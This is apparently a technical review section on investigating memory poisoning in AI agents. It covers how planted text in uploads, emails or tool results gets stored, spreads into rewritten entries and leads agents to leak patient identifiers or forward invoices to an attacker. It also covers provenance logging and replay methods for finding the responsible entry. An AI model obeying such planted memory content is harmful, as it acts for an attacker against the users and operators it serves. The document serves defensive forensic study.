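Even when a source is known at first, systems often lose it. Ahad and colleagues describe how this happens in what they call the trust laundering chain, which has four steps:

1. Write: an attacker uploads a document, and the content filters pass it.
2. Store: the memory system saves it without a source label, so it has the same standing as every genuine document.
3. Retrieve: in later sessions, the system returns it because it matches the agents' queries.
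4. Comply: an agent treats it as company policy and produces the prohibited output.

The test system also saved the agents' outputs to the shared store between sessions. Agents could therefore later retrieve a report based on the false policy as if it were the organisation's own knowledge, and its text would not mention the uploaded document. In 59 of 65 valid cases, the agents cited the false policy in their reasoning as grounds for including the identifier.

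The store was ChromaDB, a vector database, and the agents ran on the LangGraph framework. Ahad and colleagues say that LangGraph and two other popular frameworks, AutoGen and CrewAI, don't by default attach a source label or check one when an agent reads a document. They conclude that the attacker's identity is permanently absent from the session logs. That may well be true, but the upload system may have its own record of who submitted the file and when. An investigator with the document's hash could search for it there.

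Labels can also disappear when a session ends. The researchers tested FIDES, a defence that labels data by trust and restricts what untrusted data can influence. FIDES keeps its labels in working state, which the software discards at the end of each session. In 101 of 110 cases, the label was gone when the document came back in the next session, and the attack succeeded in all 101. FIDES was not designed for this situation, and within a single session it blocked 99 of 101 attacks.

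The researchers' remedy is to write the label "external" into the document's metadata in ChromaDB at upload. The label was still present in all 55 demonstrations. This is a small change and probably worth making in any shared document store, even if the operator does not use the label to block actions.

A rule that labels only uploads would not have helped with m412. The memory manager wrote that entry after reading an external email, so the rule would have treated it as internal. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge a closely related gap, in which a summary that includes content from an external document is labeled internal.

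A stricter rule gives every new entry the lowest trust level of anything the writing component read:

trust(m) = minimum of trust(x) over all inputs x used to write m

This rule would correctly label m412 as external. It would also label as external a genuine preference that the user stated in the same session, if the memory manager read the whole conversation at once. After a few months, most of an email assistant's memory could have the lowest label, and the operator would learn very little from it. Running the memory manager separately on the user's messages and on outside material would keep the labels more informative, but it would require extra model calls and might miss some preferences that only make sense when both are read together.

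### How copies spread through memory

Merging and rewriting create another difficulty, because the poisoned text may end up in entries that look nothing like the original. The best measurements so far come from MemoryDojo, a benchmark Yang and colleagues developed with researchers at Microsoft. It contains 155 multi-session trajectories, each a series of tasks that an agent carries out with the same memory. In 93, all the tasks come from one domain, such as banking. Another 31 mix tasks from four domains, and the last 31 use the same mixed tasks after a long history of harmless conversation.

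The attacker adds hostile text to one tool result and does nothing more. A language model compares the memory entries with that text and sorts them into four groups: exact copies, which keep the text word for word; transformed copies, which keep its instruction or meaning in other words; fragmented copies, which keep only part of the meaning; and entries with no trace of it.

A hash search finds only exact copies. To find altered copies, an investigator needs parent links or a comparison by meaning. A comparison by meaning can be wrong, and so can the benchmark's results, because they depend on the judging model.

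Yang and colleagues separated the original poison from its copies by comparing memory before and after the session in which the attack arrived. They counted everything poisoned in that first write as the original. When later sessions retrieved those entries, they attributed the retrieval to persistence, and they attributed retrieval of entries that the memory system had created or altered afterwards to propagation.

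The table gives their results for the 93 single-domain trajectories with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and attack text not tuned to the memory system. The last three columns divide the sessions that retrieved poison.

| Memory system | Poison written | Later sessions that retrieved poison | Original only | New or altered entries only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 31.7% |
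| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 81.9% | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 77.3% | 1.7% | 21.0% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 78.1% | 0.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 62.4% | 6.6% | 31.1% |

The original entry was present in most of these sessions, so finding and deleting it is a good start, but often not enough. With A-MEM, about 40% of the sessions that retrieved poison included at least one new or altered entry, which would have remained if someone had deleted only the original just before the session. When the attack text was tuned to the memory system, the share rose to between 37% and 63%, depending on the system.

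Poison may spread more in real agents than in MemoryDojo, which leaves retrieved memories out of the record it passes to the memory system after each session to avoid copying old entries into new ones. A product that saves whole transcripts, including the memories in the prompt, would probably create more copies of a poisoned entry.

Yang and colleagues suggest that Mem0's figure in the first column is low because its fact extraction drops some of the hostile text. This is good for security, but any hostile text that gets through is less likely to match the original wording.

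Parent links would let an operator find the copies, but the links depend on what counts as a parent. A cautious rule treats every entry the agent retrieves in a session as a parent of everything it writes afterwards in that session. With A-MEM, this rule would mark the entries from about 90% of later sessions as descendants of the poison, although the agent carried out the attacker's aim in only 23% of those sessions. Deleting the marked entries would remove most of the agent's useful memory along with the poison. A narrower rule that requires similar wording would miss many transformed and fragmented copies.

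It is probably best to record the broad links and use them as a list of entries to examine. The list is likely to be shorter for an agent with a fuller memory. When the trajectories began with about fifty sessions of harmless conversation, between 5% (with Graphiti) and 44% (with Memora) of later sessions retrieved poison.

The benchmark also shows why the contents of the store can differ from what the agent receives. In one Graphiti run, the store held an exact copy of the hostile text, but the facts that the search returned did not include it. In a Memora run, the search returned twelve facts, none of which contained the hostile text, but the system also added seven linked episodes to the prompt, and one of them did contain it. An investigator who checked only the search results would have concluded that the agent never received the text.

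### Logging retrievals that the agent does not request

Implicit retrieval does not appear in a log of the agent's tool calls. Leong points out that operators can record it by having the software log its own retrievals, and that a standard format for this already exists.

The format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of attributes. Spans that belong to the same request form a trace. The software around the agent can create a span for every memory search, so the log no longer depends on what the agent calls.

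OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for retrievals. Only the operation name is always required. The data source ID is required where it applies, and the number of results requested is recommended. The query text and the retrieved documents' IDs and relevance scores are opt-in. In the invoice case, the default record would therefore show that the software searched memory on 13 April, but not that it found m412. An operator who wants to investigate poisoning has to turn on the recording of document IDs.

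Memory operations also have their own spans. The monitoring company Latitude lists five in its documentation: creating, updating, deleting and searching entries, and an "upsert", which creates or updates an entry without the caller specifying which. A deletion without an entry ID wipes the whole store, so investigators should not read a missing ID there as a gap in the log.

These spans don't hold a full provenance record. A GitHub comment by the contributor nagkumar91 lists the core attributes of the memory proposal: the store's ID, the entry's ID, and optionally the entry's content, the query and the number of search results. None of these attributes records where an entry came from or which entries it was based on, but operators can add their own fields for this. They should also check that a search span lists the ID of every entry it returned, since a result count of two would not show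 that m412 was one of them.

The trace may fill part of the gap. If the agent reads an email and writes a memory within one request, both spans have the same trace ID, and the investigator can see what the agent read just before the write. If the memory manager runs later as a background job, this connection may be missing, so the operator has to pass the session ID to that job.

Leong's description of this kind of logging as available today is true but slightly optimistic. The standard still has "Development" status, so field names may change. OpenTelemetry also tells makers of existing integrations based on version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old format unless the operator opts in to the new one, so upgrading alone may not produce the new spans. Operators must also explicitly enable the capture of prompts and responses in the integration for OpenAI's software library, according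 to the database company Greptime (2026).

To save money, many operators keep only a random sample of their traces. That works well for measuring response times, but an investigation of memory poisoning needs two particular traces, the write and the retrieval, which may be weeks apart. If an operator keeps 10% of traces at random, the chance of having both the write of 2 March and the retrieval of 13 April is 1%, so memory events should be exempt from sampling.

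A retrieval span also records only the memories that arrive by the route that creates it. Letta, for example, always keeps core memory blocks in the prompt, and in one MemoryDojo run, poison from session 1 was still reaching the prompt through such a block in session 20. This required no search, so a search log would not show it. The safest approach is to record the IDs and hashes of all memory entries in the final prompt, just before the software sends it to the model. This covers memories from searches, linked episodes and permanent blocks.

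Better logging helps when someone is trying to explain a particular bad action, but it does not make Leong's retrieval rule a more precise detector.

### Gaps in existing systems

Operators would have trouble finding a complete, tested provenance system. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works and found three gaps. Few systems combine detailed provenance with support for several uses, such as debugging, security and auditing. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the whole chain of provenance. The works also rarely report logs that reveal tampering or logs that a trusted party has vouched for.

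The second gap matters most for memory poisoning. A system may record tool calls well but lose the link between an email and a memory, or between a memory and a later payment. Testing each part separately would not reveal the missing link.

The survey also distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it. Entry m412 influenced the second email on 13 April, but no evidence supports that email because the user never asked for the forwarding. At best, most logs record what may have influenced an action. The difference is easy to miss when an agent cites a stored preference to explain what it did, because the citation looks like a justification.

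These findings cover the works that the researchers reached by following citations from fifteen starting points, and other systems may exist. The researchers classified the works without an independent second reviewer. They also warn that the 17 unreviewed preprints among the 71 works are concentrated in the areas with the sharpest gaps. Commercial products may have better logs than the published research suggests, but an operator would have to ask the vendor for evidence.

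### Storage, privacy and deletion

trackr.live calls log retention "a real budget fight". Its example is a platform with 4,000 daily users who each create six to twelve memory entries, or 24,000 to 48,000 writes a day. At an assumed 1 kilobyte per event, the higher figure comes to about 18 gigabytes a year, which is not much. Retrievals add more. If each user makes 20 requests a day and the log holds 100 bytes for each of ten retrieved entries, that is another 29 gigabytes a year.

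The storage cost depends mainly on whether the operator also keeps the text. Saving the full prompt for each of those 80,000 daily requests, at 50 kilobytes each, would take about 1.5 terabytes a year. IDs, hashes and source labels take less space, and although fast searchable storage can make even these expensive, cost is a weak reason to delete them early.

How long the operator keeps the records matters more. If write events are deleted after 30 days, the record of m412 disappears on 1 April, twelve days before the agent uses the entry. A longer fixed period can fail in the same way, because an entry can stay in memory for years. It makes more sense to keep the write record for as long as the entry or anything derived from it exists, and for some months after that. Retrieval records can be kept for a fixed period, based on how long people usually take to notice a wrong payment or a leaked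 file.

Privacy is the stronger objection to long retention. Memory entries contain personal details by design, and a complete log would keep every version of them, including those the user has corrected or deleted. OpenTelemetry warns that prompts and responses are likely to contain sensitive information. As the software company TrueFoundry notes, the standard describes how to record such content but leaves operators to decide whether to capture, redact or keep it.

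trackr.live recommends keeping only IDs, source information, trust levels and hashes in the long-term copy. This preserves the trail to message 31, and if the email is still in the mail archive, the investigator can check that its hash matches. If the email is gone, the hash can't bring the text back. Replaying an incident also requires the original text, so deleting it early limits what an investigation can do later. One compromise is to keep encrypted text for a few months with tight access restrictions, and the other fields for longer.

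Hashes don't fully hide short entries. Someone who obtains the log can hash thousands of likely sentences, such as "User prefers invoices in euros", and look for matches. To prevent this, the software can add a long random value to each entry before hashing and keep that value outside the log. Destroying the random value later makes guessing impractical.

Keeping only hashes and IDs in the log also helps with deletion requests. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR let people ask for their personal data to be erased, with some exceptions. Removing an event from an append-only log would break its chain of hashes, but the operator can erase the text and the random value and leave the chain intact. Even then, a record the operator can still link to a person may count as personal data, so the IDs also need a deletion date.

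Deleting an entry may not remove the information in it. The MemoryDojo results suggest that summaries and task records often contain copies, and the parent links that help trace poison can also help the operator find them. Deletion can also destroy evidence. A user who notices m412 on the settings page on 20 April will probably delete it immediately. If the software then erases every trace, nobody can find out which email it came from or which other users received that email. Keeping the message ID, the hash, and the write and retrieval times for a limited period would let the operator check without keeping the text the user wanted gone.

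## Replaying an incident to find the memory responsible

Provenance records can show which entries an agent received before it did something harmful, but not which of them caused the action. In the invoice case, the prompt on 13 April contained both m97 and m412. Counterfactual replay tests each entry by running the incident again with that entry removed or neutralised. If the agent no longer sends the second email without m412 but still sends it without m97, m412 changed its behaviour, though the replay doesn't show who wrote m412 or why.

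In published tests, replay usually finds the responsible entry when a single entry caused the harm. It can fail completely when several entries have the same effect. Reliably identifying the responsible entry also requires more runs than most of these tests used, and more complete records than many operators keep.

Having a language model read the log and name the cause takes less computation than replaying the incident, but it works poorly. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) cites an accuracy of about 14% for the best such method at identifying the step that caused a failure in Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs. Ahad and colleagues applied three log-reading methods from the same benchmark to 64 failures they had caused with poisoned memory. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another split them evenly between the model and memory, and the third gave an ambiguous answer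 every time.

### How MemAudit ranks entries

MemAudit, the method by Tan and colleagues, starts from one or more harmful events. Each event consists of a query q*, the harmful output y* and the entries retrieved for that query. The audit then goes as follows:

1. Leave one retrieved entry out of the store, run the query again and measure how much the harm falls.
2. Do this for every retrieved entry in every harmful event, and add up each entry's results.
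3. Score every entry in the store for contradictions with similar entries.
4. Combine the two scores and rank all entries.
5. Delete the entries at the top of the ranking.

The score from the replays is the counterfactual memory influence score, or CMIS:

CMIS(mᵢ) = h(q*, y*) − h(q*, f(q*, R(q*, M \ {mᵢ})))

Here h measures harm, and M \ {mᵢ} is the store without entry mᵢ. The first term is the harm in the original incident, and the second is the harm in the rerun. In the tests, h is either 1 or 0, so an entry's total is the number of events in which leaving it out stopped the harm.

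The contradiction score, CAS, adds up an entry's conflicts with its neighbours, which are the entries closest to it in meaning:

CAS(mᵢ) = sum over neighbours mⱼ of w(mᵢ, mⱼ) × sim(mᵢ, mⱼ)

A language model trained to recognise contradictions supplies w, and sim is the similarity between the two entries. MemAudit puts both scores on a common scale and combines them with a weight α, which Tan and colleagues set to 0.6:

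DS(mᵢ) = α × CMIS(mᵢ) + (1 − α) × CAS(mᵢ)

In the invoice case, leaving out m412 stops the second email and leaving out m97 does not, so their replay scores are 1 and 0. Neither entry contradicts the other. If both contradiction scores are 0, the combined scores are 0.6 for m412 and 0 for m97, which correctly ranks m412 higher.

The contradiction score is less helpful in a personal assistant's memory. A conflict between a true entry and a false one raises both entries' scores by about the same amount, so the false entry stands out only if it conflicts with more neighbours. Scores also rise when a user changes their mind. If someone first asked for invoices in dollars and later in euros, the two entries contradict each other even though both are genuine.

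### What MemAudit achieved

Tan and colleagues tested the method against MINJA, the attack carried out through ordinary queries, on two tasks. In question answering, the poisoned records led the agent to give wrong answer labels on a certain topic. In web shopping, they led it to buy one particular brand. Poisoned records made up 20% of the memory store in the first task and 15% in the second. The table gives the attack success rate with GPT-4o as the agent.

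| What the auditor deleted | Question answering | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Random entries | 74.0% | 87.3% |
| The most often retrieved entries | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| The entries that most contradict their neighbours | 58.0% | 78.3% |
| The entries that MemAudit ranked highest | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every method deleted the same number of entries, so MemAudit's advantage comes from choosing better ones to delete. The result depends heavily on α, the weight given to replay. At 0 the audit uses only contradictions, and at 1 it uses only replay. The next table shows the attack success rate after the audit at each weight.

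| Task and model | α = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, GPT-4o | 46% | 43% | 34% | 0% | 29% | 32% |
| Question answering, DeepSeek | 49% | 36% | 24% | 10% | 22% | 28% |
| Web shopping, GPT-4o | 47% | 41% | 36% | 0% | 31% | 48% |
| Web shopping, DeepSeek | 50% | 35% | 31% | 0% | 40% | 46% |

The best weight is 0.6 in every row, and also for GPT-4o-mini on both tasks. If both scores run from 0 to 1, this is partly because any weight above 0.5 always ranks an entry with the highest replay score above one that only contradicts its neighbours. But that doesn't explain why results get so much worse again at 0.8. The sweep also used the same tasks as the main results, so it gives little reason to expect that 0.6 would be best for another agent's memory. An operator who picked 0.4 or 0.8 might leave about a third of the attacks working.

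The harm score also made the task easier. Tan and colleagues say that the auditor does not know the attacker's aim, but their score for web shopping counts a run as harmful only if the agent buys the attacker's chosen product. This is reasonable for an incident like the second invoice, where the wrong address is already known. Such a score is harder to write when the agent has recommended a slightly worse supplier and nobody is sure what it should have recommended.

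It isn't clear how precise the results are, because the published figures are averages over ten runs with no error bars and no stated number of test questions. In question answering, all the results for MemAudit at its standard weight are multiples of 10%, which might mean there were only ten questions. If so, a result of 0% would be consistent with a true rate of up to 26%. For DeepSeek with 20% poison, the paper reports 10% in its main results and 0% in its analysis of different amounts of poison. The difference could be a single question, but without published code no one can check which figure is right.

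The audit also measured success on the same tasks that had produced its harmful events. The results therefore show that deleting the entries stopped incidents the auditor had already found, but not whether it would stop different incidents caused by the same poison, or how many useful memories the agent lost. All three models date from 2024, and newer agents may respond differently to both the attack and the deletions.

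The method stops working when more of the store is poisoned. On GPT-4o, attack success after the audit was 60% in question answering with 25% of the store poisoned, and 86.7% in web shopping with 24% poisoned. We can't easily tell how much the audit still helped at these levels, because the paper uses the same pre-audit attack success rate as the baseline for every amount of poison. Tan and colleagues attribute the failure to poisoned entries starting to support each other, so that removing one has little effect. They suggest restoring an earlier copy of the whole store in such cases.

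### Two entries that each suffice

This can happen with only two entries. Suppose entries A and B each tell the agent to forward invoices, and either one alone is enough to make it do so.

| Entries in the prompt | Harm |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| A only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing entry A changes nothing because entry B is still there, so A's replay score is 1 − 1 = 0. B's score is 0 for the same reason. Removing one entry at a time would therefore miss both, although together they are entirely responsible.

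The same thing could easily happen in the invoice case, because m430, the record of the completed task, also includes the forwarding. If an investigator replays the incident on 20 April against the current store and leaves out m412, the agent may retrieve m430 and forward the invoice anyway. The result depends on how much of the poison reaches the prompt, even if the store as a whole contains very little.

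The opposite error occurs when harm requires both entries, as in the earlier billing desk example. Removing either one stops the harm, so each scores 1, and the scores add up to twice the harm that occurred. Shah describes this problem for the steps of an agent's run and solves it with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among several contributors. The method adds the contributors one at a time, records how much each changes the result, and averages the changes over all possible orders.

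For entries A and B, there are two orders. If A comes first, it raises the harm from 0 to 1. If it comes second, the harm is already 1 and A adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore

½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

B also gets ½, and the values add up to the total harm. When both entries are necessary, the entry that comes second gets the credit, so each again gets ½. Shah checked the method on a synthetic example with a known answer, in which two steps jointly caused the failure. The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step.

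This method takes many runs, because ten entries have 1,024 possible combinations and each needs several runs. Shah reduces the number of runs by sampling only some of the orders. An investigator could also test each entry in two ways, by leaving it out of the full set and by including it alone. With ten entries, this takes only 22 combinations, counting the full set and the empty one. It would expose both A and B, since each causes the harm alone, but it would miss a case in which the harm requires any two of three entries.

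Provenance can shorten the search. If the record shows that m430 came from a session that used m412, the investigator can remove both together. It also helps to start with a run that has no memories. If the harm still occurs, memory was not necessary for it, and testing individual entries is unlikely to explain the incident.

### How many replays are enough

Agents don't always do the same thing twice, so a single replay can mislead. The MemAudit algorithm replays each event once per memory entry. If harm occurs in 70% of runs, leaving out a harmless entry will seem to prevent it 30% of the time. Adding up results over many events reduces this error, but an operator investigating one wrong payment has only one event.

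The remedy is to run each version several times and compare the rates. Suppose harm occurs in 70% of runs with an entry and in 20% without it. The number of runs needed per version is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With p₁ = 0.7, p₂ = 0.2 and p̄ = 0.45, n comes to 14.3, so the investigator needs about 15 runs with the entry and 15 without. An exact test, which is safer for samples this small, needs just under 20 of each.

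Smaller effects take far more runs to detect. If removing the entry lowers the rate only from 70% to 50%, each version needs about 93 runs. Testing several entries also increases the risk of blaming a harmless one. With four entries and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false finding could be as high as 20%. Testing each entry at a 1.25% error rate limits the total risk to 5% but raises the number of runs to 21 per version, or 105 for the full set and four removals. This is practical for a serious incident if each run takes a few minutes, but not for every odd answer a user reports.

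Pan and colleagues, who use replay to train a detector, found that three replays per memory worked about as well as five. An investigation may need more than three, because it has to get the right answer for one particular entry, while random errors in individual labels partly cancel out over a large training set.

### Counterfactual Composition Testing

Ahad and colleagues developed Counterfactual Composition Testing (CCT) for false policies in a shared document store. CCT, too, starts with three runs of the whole system, to confirm that at least two produce the harm. It then removes entries one at a time, starting with the most frequently retrieved, and runs the system three times without each. It stops at the first entry whose removal prevents the harm in at least two of the three runs.

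CCT identified the poisoned entry in 21 of 25 attack scenarios. Ahad and colleagues exclude one scenario because the harm did not recur in the initial runs, so their headline figure is 87.5% (21 of 24). The 95% confidence interval is 69% to 96%, but the real uncertainty is larger because the scenarios reuse only eight poisoned entries. In the other three failures, the model gpt-oss-20b kept putting patient identifiers into reports after the poisoned entry was gone. The researchers attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had built up in memory.

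CCT raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 19%. These scenarios are also a limited test, because CCT stops if the initial runs produce no harm and so cannot attribute harm to the wrong entry. A harder test would use scenarios where something other than memory caused the harm, such as a mistake by the model, and count how often CCT attributed the harm to a memory.

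The reported results come from the last of six rounds of testing, and the researchers changed the procedure between rounds. CCT found the cause in 76% to 84% of the 25 scenarios, depending on the round, and two rounds had one false alarm each. The researchers say the sixth round was the first to meet all their criteria, although the second seems to meet them too. Testing on new scenarios would give a better idea of how CCT performs.

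Three runs are probably too few when harm is less consistent. At the earlier rates of 70% and 20%, the initial check has a 78% chance of confirming the harm. If CCT then tests two harmless entries before the poisoned one, each has a 22% chance of being wrongly identified as the cause when it is tested. Overall, CCT would correctly identify the poisoned entry about 43% of the time and wrongly identify a harmless one about 30% of the time. CCT did better in the published scenarios, presumably because the harm was more consistent or the poisoned entry was tested early.

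Ahad and colleagues report that RAGForensics, an earlier tool that traces poisoned documents by examining their content, found none of the 25 causes. But they had selected their false policies to pass content filters, which put a content-based method at a severe disadvantage. The comparison is therefore good evidence that replay can find poison that reads like an ordinary policy, but weak evidence about how RAGForensics would perform on more obvious attacks.

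### Finding the step as well as the entry

Other replay methods look for the step at which a run went wrong. Shah's Causal Agent Replay keeps the steps before a chosen point, lets the agent decide again from there, and repeats this many times. If the harm rate falls, that decision mattered. The method can also edit the history the agent receives, so an investigator could remove m412 just before the agent chooses the recipients.

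When an agent decides again at an early step, it also redoes every later step, so an irrelevant early step can seem important because a later, decisive step goes right the second time. Shah therefore chooses the last step at which a new decision still has a statistically clear effect. In the invoice case, this would probably be the decision to write to two recipients, not the mail tool call that carried it out. The investigator would then need to test the memories in the prompt at that point.

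*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether changing a step would have repaired the run. A language model suggests several corrections for each step, and the system reruns the remaining steps with each correction. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction leads to success. This helps find a repair, but it can overstate the number of causes. If a run has a 30% chance of succeeding by luck, trying three irrelevant corrections gives a 66% chance of at least one success. A real repair also may not reveal the original cause. For example, cancelling the second email would fix the run of 13 April but leave m412 in memory.

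Neither method has a published test on memory poisoning. Shah validated Causal Agent Replay on small synthetic examples and left real tools with side effects out of scope. *CausalFlow* deals with agent failures in general. Both methods are probably most useful for narrowing down a long run before an investigator starts testing individual memories.

### What a faithful replay needs

A replay should differ from the original incident only in the entry under test. In their replays, Pan and colleagues give both versions the same model, tool state, environment and random seed. For a memory incident, an investigator needs at least the following:

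| What has to match | What can happen if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Model version | Another model may ignore the entry or follow it more readily |
| Memory snapshot | Copies written after the incident can cause the harm again |
| Retrieved set | A new search may return different entries |
| Tool state | The agent may find other emails, files or account balances |
| Sampling settings | More or less randomness changes how often the harm occurs |

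The system prompt and the agent software should match too, since an update to either can change what the agent does with the same memories.

Replays from identical snapshots may still differ from the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated agent environment and continued each one with a fixed sequence of actions and no language model. The simulated tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 of 24 at the higher one, because the snapshots had not saved the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original.

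The final result of the task was the same in all these runs, so comparing only the outcomes would have hidden the differences. An investigator should therefore first replay the incident with nothing removed and compare the steps with the original log. Comparing two replays isn't enough, because both can contain the same error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report this agreement rate whenever they claim that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour. They found no earlier method that reports it.

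An exact match may be impossible with a model that runs on a provider's servers. Shah notes that outputs can vary even when the temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero, because of rounding and because the provider processes requests in batches of different sizes. Some current models don't let users set the temperature. Without an exact match, the investigator can only check that unedited replays produce the harm about as often as expected, and compare rates over many runs.

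The result also depends on how the investigator removes an entry. If they delete it from the store and search again, the next-best match takes its place, which might be a second poisoned entry or a useful memory that changes the result for unrelated reasons. Dropping the entry from the recorded retrieved set avoids this but shortens the prompt. Replacing it with a neutral note of similar length is probably the cleanest test of the entry's content, though deleting it and searching again better tests whether deletion would fix the live system. MemAudit mixed these approaches because the question-answering agent logged its retrieved entries and the shopping agent did not.

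A replay can also understate what an entry did. Suppose on 13 April the agent had saved the outside address in the user's contacts as the client's billing desk. A replay of a later incident without m412 might still send an invoice there, because the contact remains. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that measuring the total effect requires starting from before the original error or also restoring the outside state, which here would mean going back to 13 April or removing the contact along with the entry.

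### When the model or the services have changed

If the provider has retired the model, the original incident can no longer be replayed exactly. An investigator can replay it on a successor, but this only tests whether the entry affects the new model. If the new model forwards the invoice only when m412 is present, that is fairly good evidence that m412 could have caused the forwarding in April. If it never forwards the invoice, the test is inconclusive, because the old model may have been easier to steer.

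Differences between models can be moderate. Ahad and colleagues tested 65 poisoned policies on five models, and the average increase in the share of outputs containing a forbidden identifier ranged from 51 to 69 percentage points, depending on the model. But an average over many entries is a poor guide to the effect of any one entry. Repeating the test on several models and reporting each result separately would help. An operator who uses a model with downloadable weights can avoid the problem by keeping a copy, if the surrounding software is also available.

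Outside services cause a different problem because they may have changed since the incident. A web page may have new text, a bank balance may be different, or a supplier may have closed its account. The usual solution is to give the agent the recorded tool results instead of contacting the services again. This works as long as the agent makes no new calls. Without m412, the agent would probably send one email fewer, so the recording would contain everything it needs. If removing an entry leads the agent to look up something new, the recording contains no result for it, and the investigator has to simulate one or stop the replay.

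Investigators should always simulate tools that change anything outside the replay. Otherwise, each replay of the incident could send the attacker another invoice.

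## What an investigation can and cannot establish

Replay can show that entry m412 changed what the agent did on 13 April. It can't show whether someone attacked the company, who did it or whether the agent is safe to use again, which the operator will usually also want to know. Part of the evidence on these questions lies outside the agent's own records.

The table lists eight possible findings, roughly from easiest to hardest to establish. The last column assumes that the operator kept the full provenance record for m412 and can replay the session.

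| Finding | Evidence needed | Innocent explanation to exclude | Invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entry existed at the time | A logged write, or a copy of the store from that day | The software created it later | Established: the log has the write of 2 March |
| Nobody has altered it since | A matching hash or signature, and a log of edits | The memory manager merged or reworded it | Established: the only edit added a link |
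| It came from a given source | A source ID that the software recorded, and matching text in the source | The user or another document supplied the same fact | Very likely: the address appears only in message 31 |
| The agent received it before acting | A log of the entries in the final prompt, with times | The search found it, but it never reached the prompt | Established for 13 April |
| It changed the action | Repeated replays with and without it | The agent would have done the same anyway | Established if the rates clearly differ |
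| Someone planted it on purpose | The source text, and evidence of purpose from outside the agent | An honest mistake, an outdated fact or a faulty summary | Open |
| A named party planted it | Mail, account and payment records | A stolen account or a forged sender | Open |
| No other poison remains | A search of the whole store that could have found it | The search could not detect this kind of entry | Not established: m430 also contains the forwarding |

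An investigator can sometimes establish a later finding without an earlier one. For example, an investigator can use replay to identify m412 as the cause even if nobody recorded where m412 came from. It is therefore best to report each finding separately, with its own evidence.

The first four findings depend on records, and an event that the software logged automatically is more reliable evidence than an agent's explanation of its own behaviour. An investigator who looked only for stated reasons would have missed about one in eleven of the false policies that Ahad and colleagues tested. An agent can also cite a stored preference that did not affect its behaviour.

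If someone may later dispute the findings, the investigator should copy the store and the logs, hash the copies and keep them elsewhere before anyone cleans the memory.

### Memory or the model

An agent can do something harmful with a poisoned entry in its prompt even though the entry didn't cause the behavior. Ahad and colleagues excluded five of their 70 false policies because the model, gpt-oss-20b, put the forbidden identifier into its reports just as often without them. In the logs, runs with these five policies would have looked like clear cases of poisoning, with a false policy in the prompt followed by the output it required.

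Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, are more concerned about the opposite error, where an operator blames the model for something memory caused. They describe a hypothetical company that keeps retraining its model while a false policy stays in the document store, so the violations keep coming back. The paper also misreads Microsoft's findings when it claims that 31 organisations are caught in this loop. Microsoft counted 31 companies that had tried to influence other people's assistants, not victims that had retrained a model.

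The paper's main evidence is the test mentioned in the previous section. Poisoned memory caused 64 failures, and one log-reading method attributed all of them to the model. The meaning of this result depends on what the method reads and which answers it can return.

The method comes from Who&When, a benchmark introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, each with the user's question and the full conversation log. Three experts marked the agent responsible and the step of the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

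Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to do the same task in three ways:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first error it finds.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half, until one step remains.

Binary search blamed the model 64 times. In the published version, the language model running the search may answer only "upper half" or "lower half", and the method blames the agent that acted at the last remaining step. A memory entry is not an agent, so this version could never name memory as the cause, however obvious the poisoning was. The other two methods also have to name an agent, and the instructions for the all-at-once method tell the language model to pick one even if none made an obvious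 mistake.

Ahad and colleagues must have adapted at least some of this, because their all-at-once version returned "memory" in 32 cases. They don't describe the new instructions and plan to release the code only once a journal or conference accepts the paper, so it is unclear whether their binary search could return "memory". If it couldn't, the result was certain before the test began and doesn't show how hard memory poisoning is to recognise.

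The paper supports the result with a very small p-value:

(1 − 0.535)⁶⁴ ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻²²

This is the probability that a method with 53.5% accuracy would be wrong 64 times in a row, if the cases were independent. It means little if the method had no way to be right. The 53.5% is also the wrong comparison, because it is the all-at-once method's accuracy at naming the responsible agent. That is a different task, on which binary search averaged only about 41%.

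Of the other two methods, the all-at-once method gave the right answer in 32 of 64 cases, which is no better than guessing between "memory" and "model". Ahad and colleagues conclude that poisoning is harder to attribute than ordinary failures, but the 95% confidence interval of 38% to 62% includes 53.5%. The step-by-step method answered "memory ambiguous" every time. They counted this as wrong, but it would be useful to an investigator because it is a good reason to run a replay.

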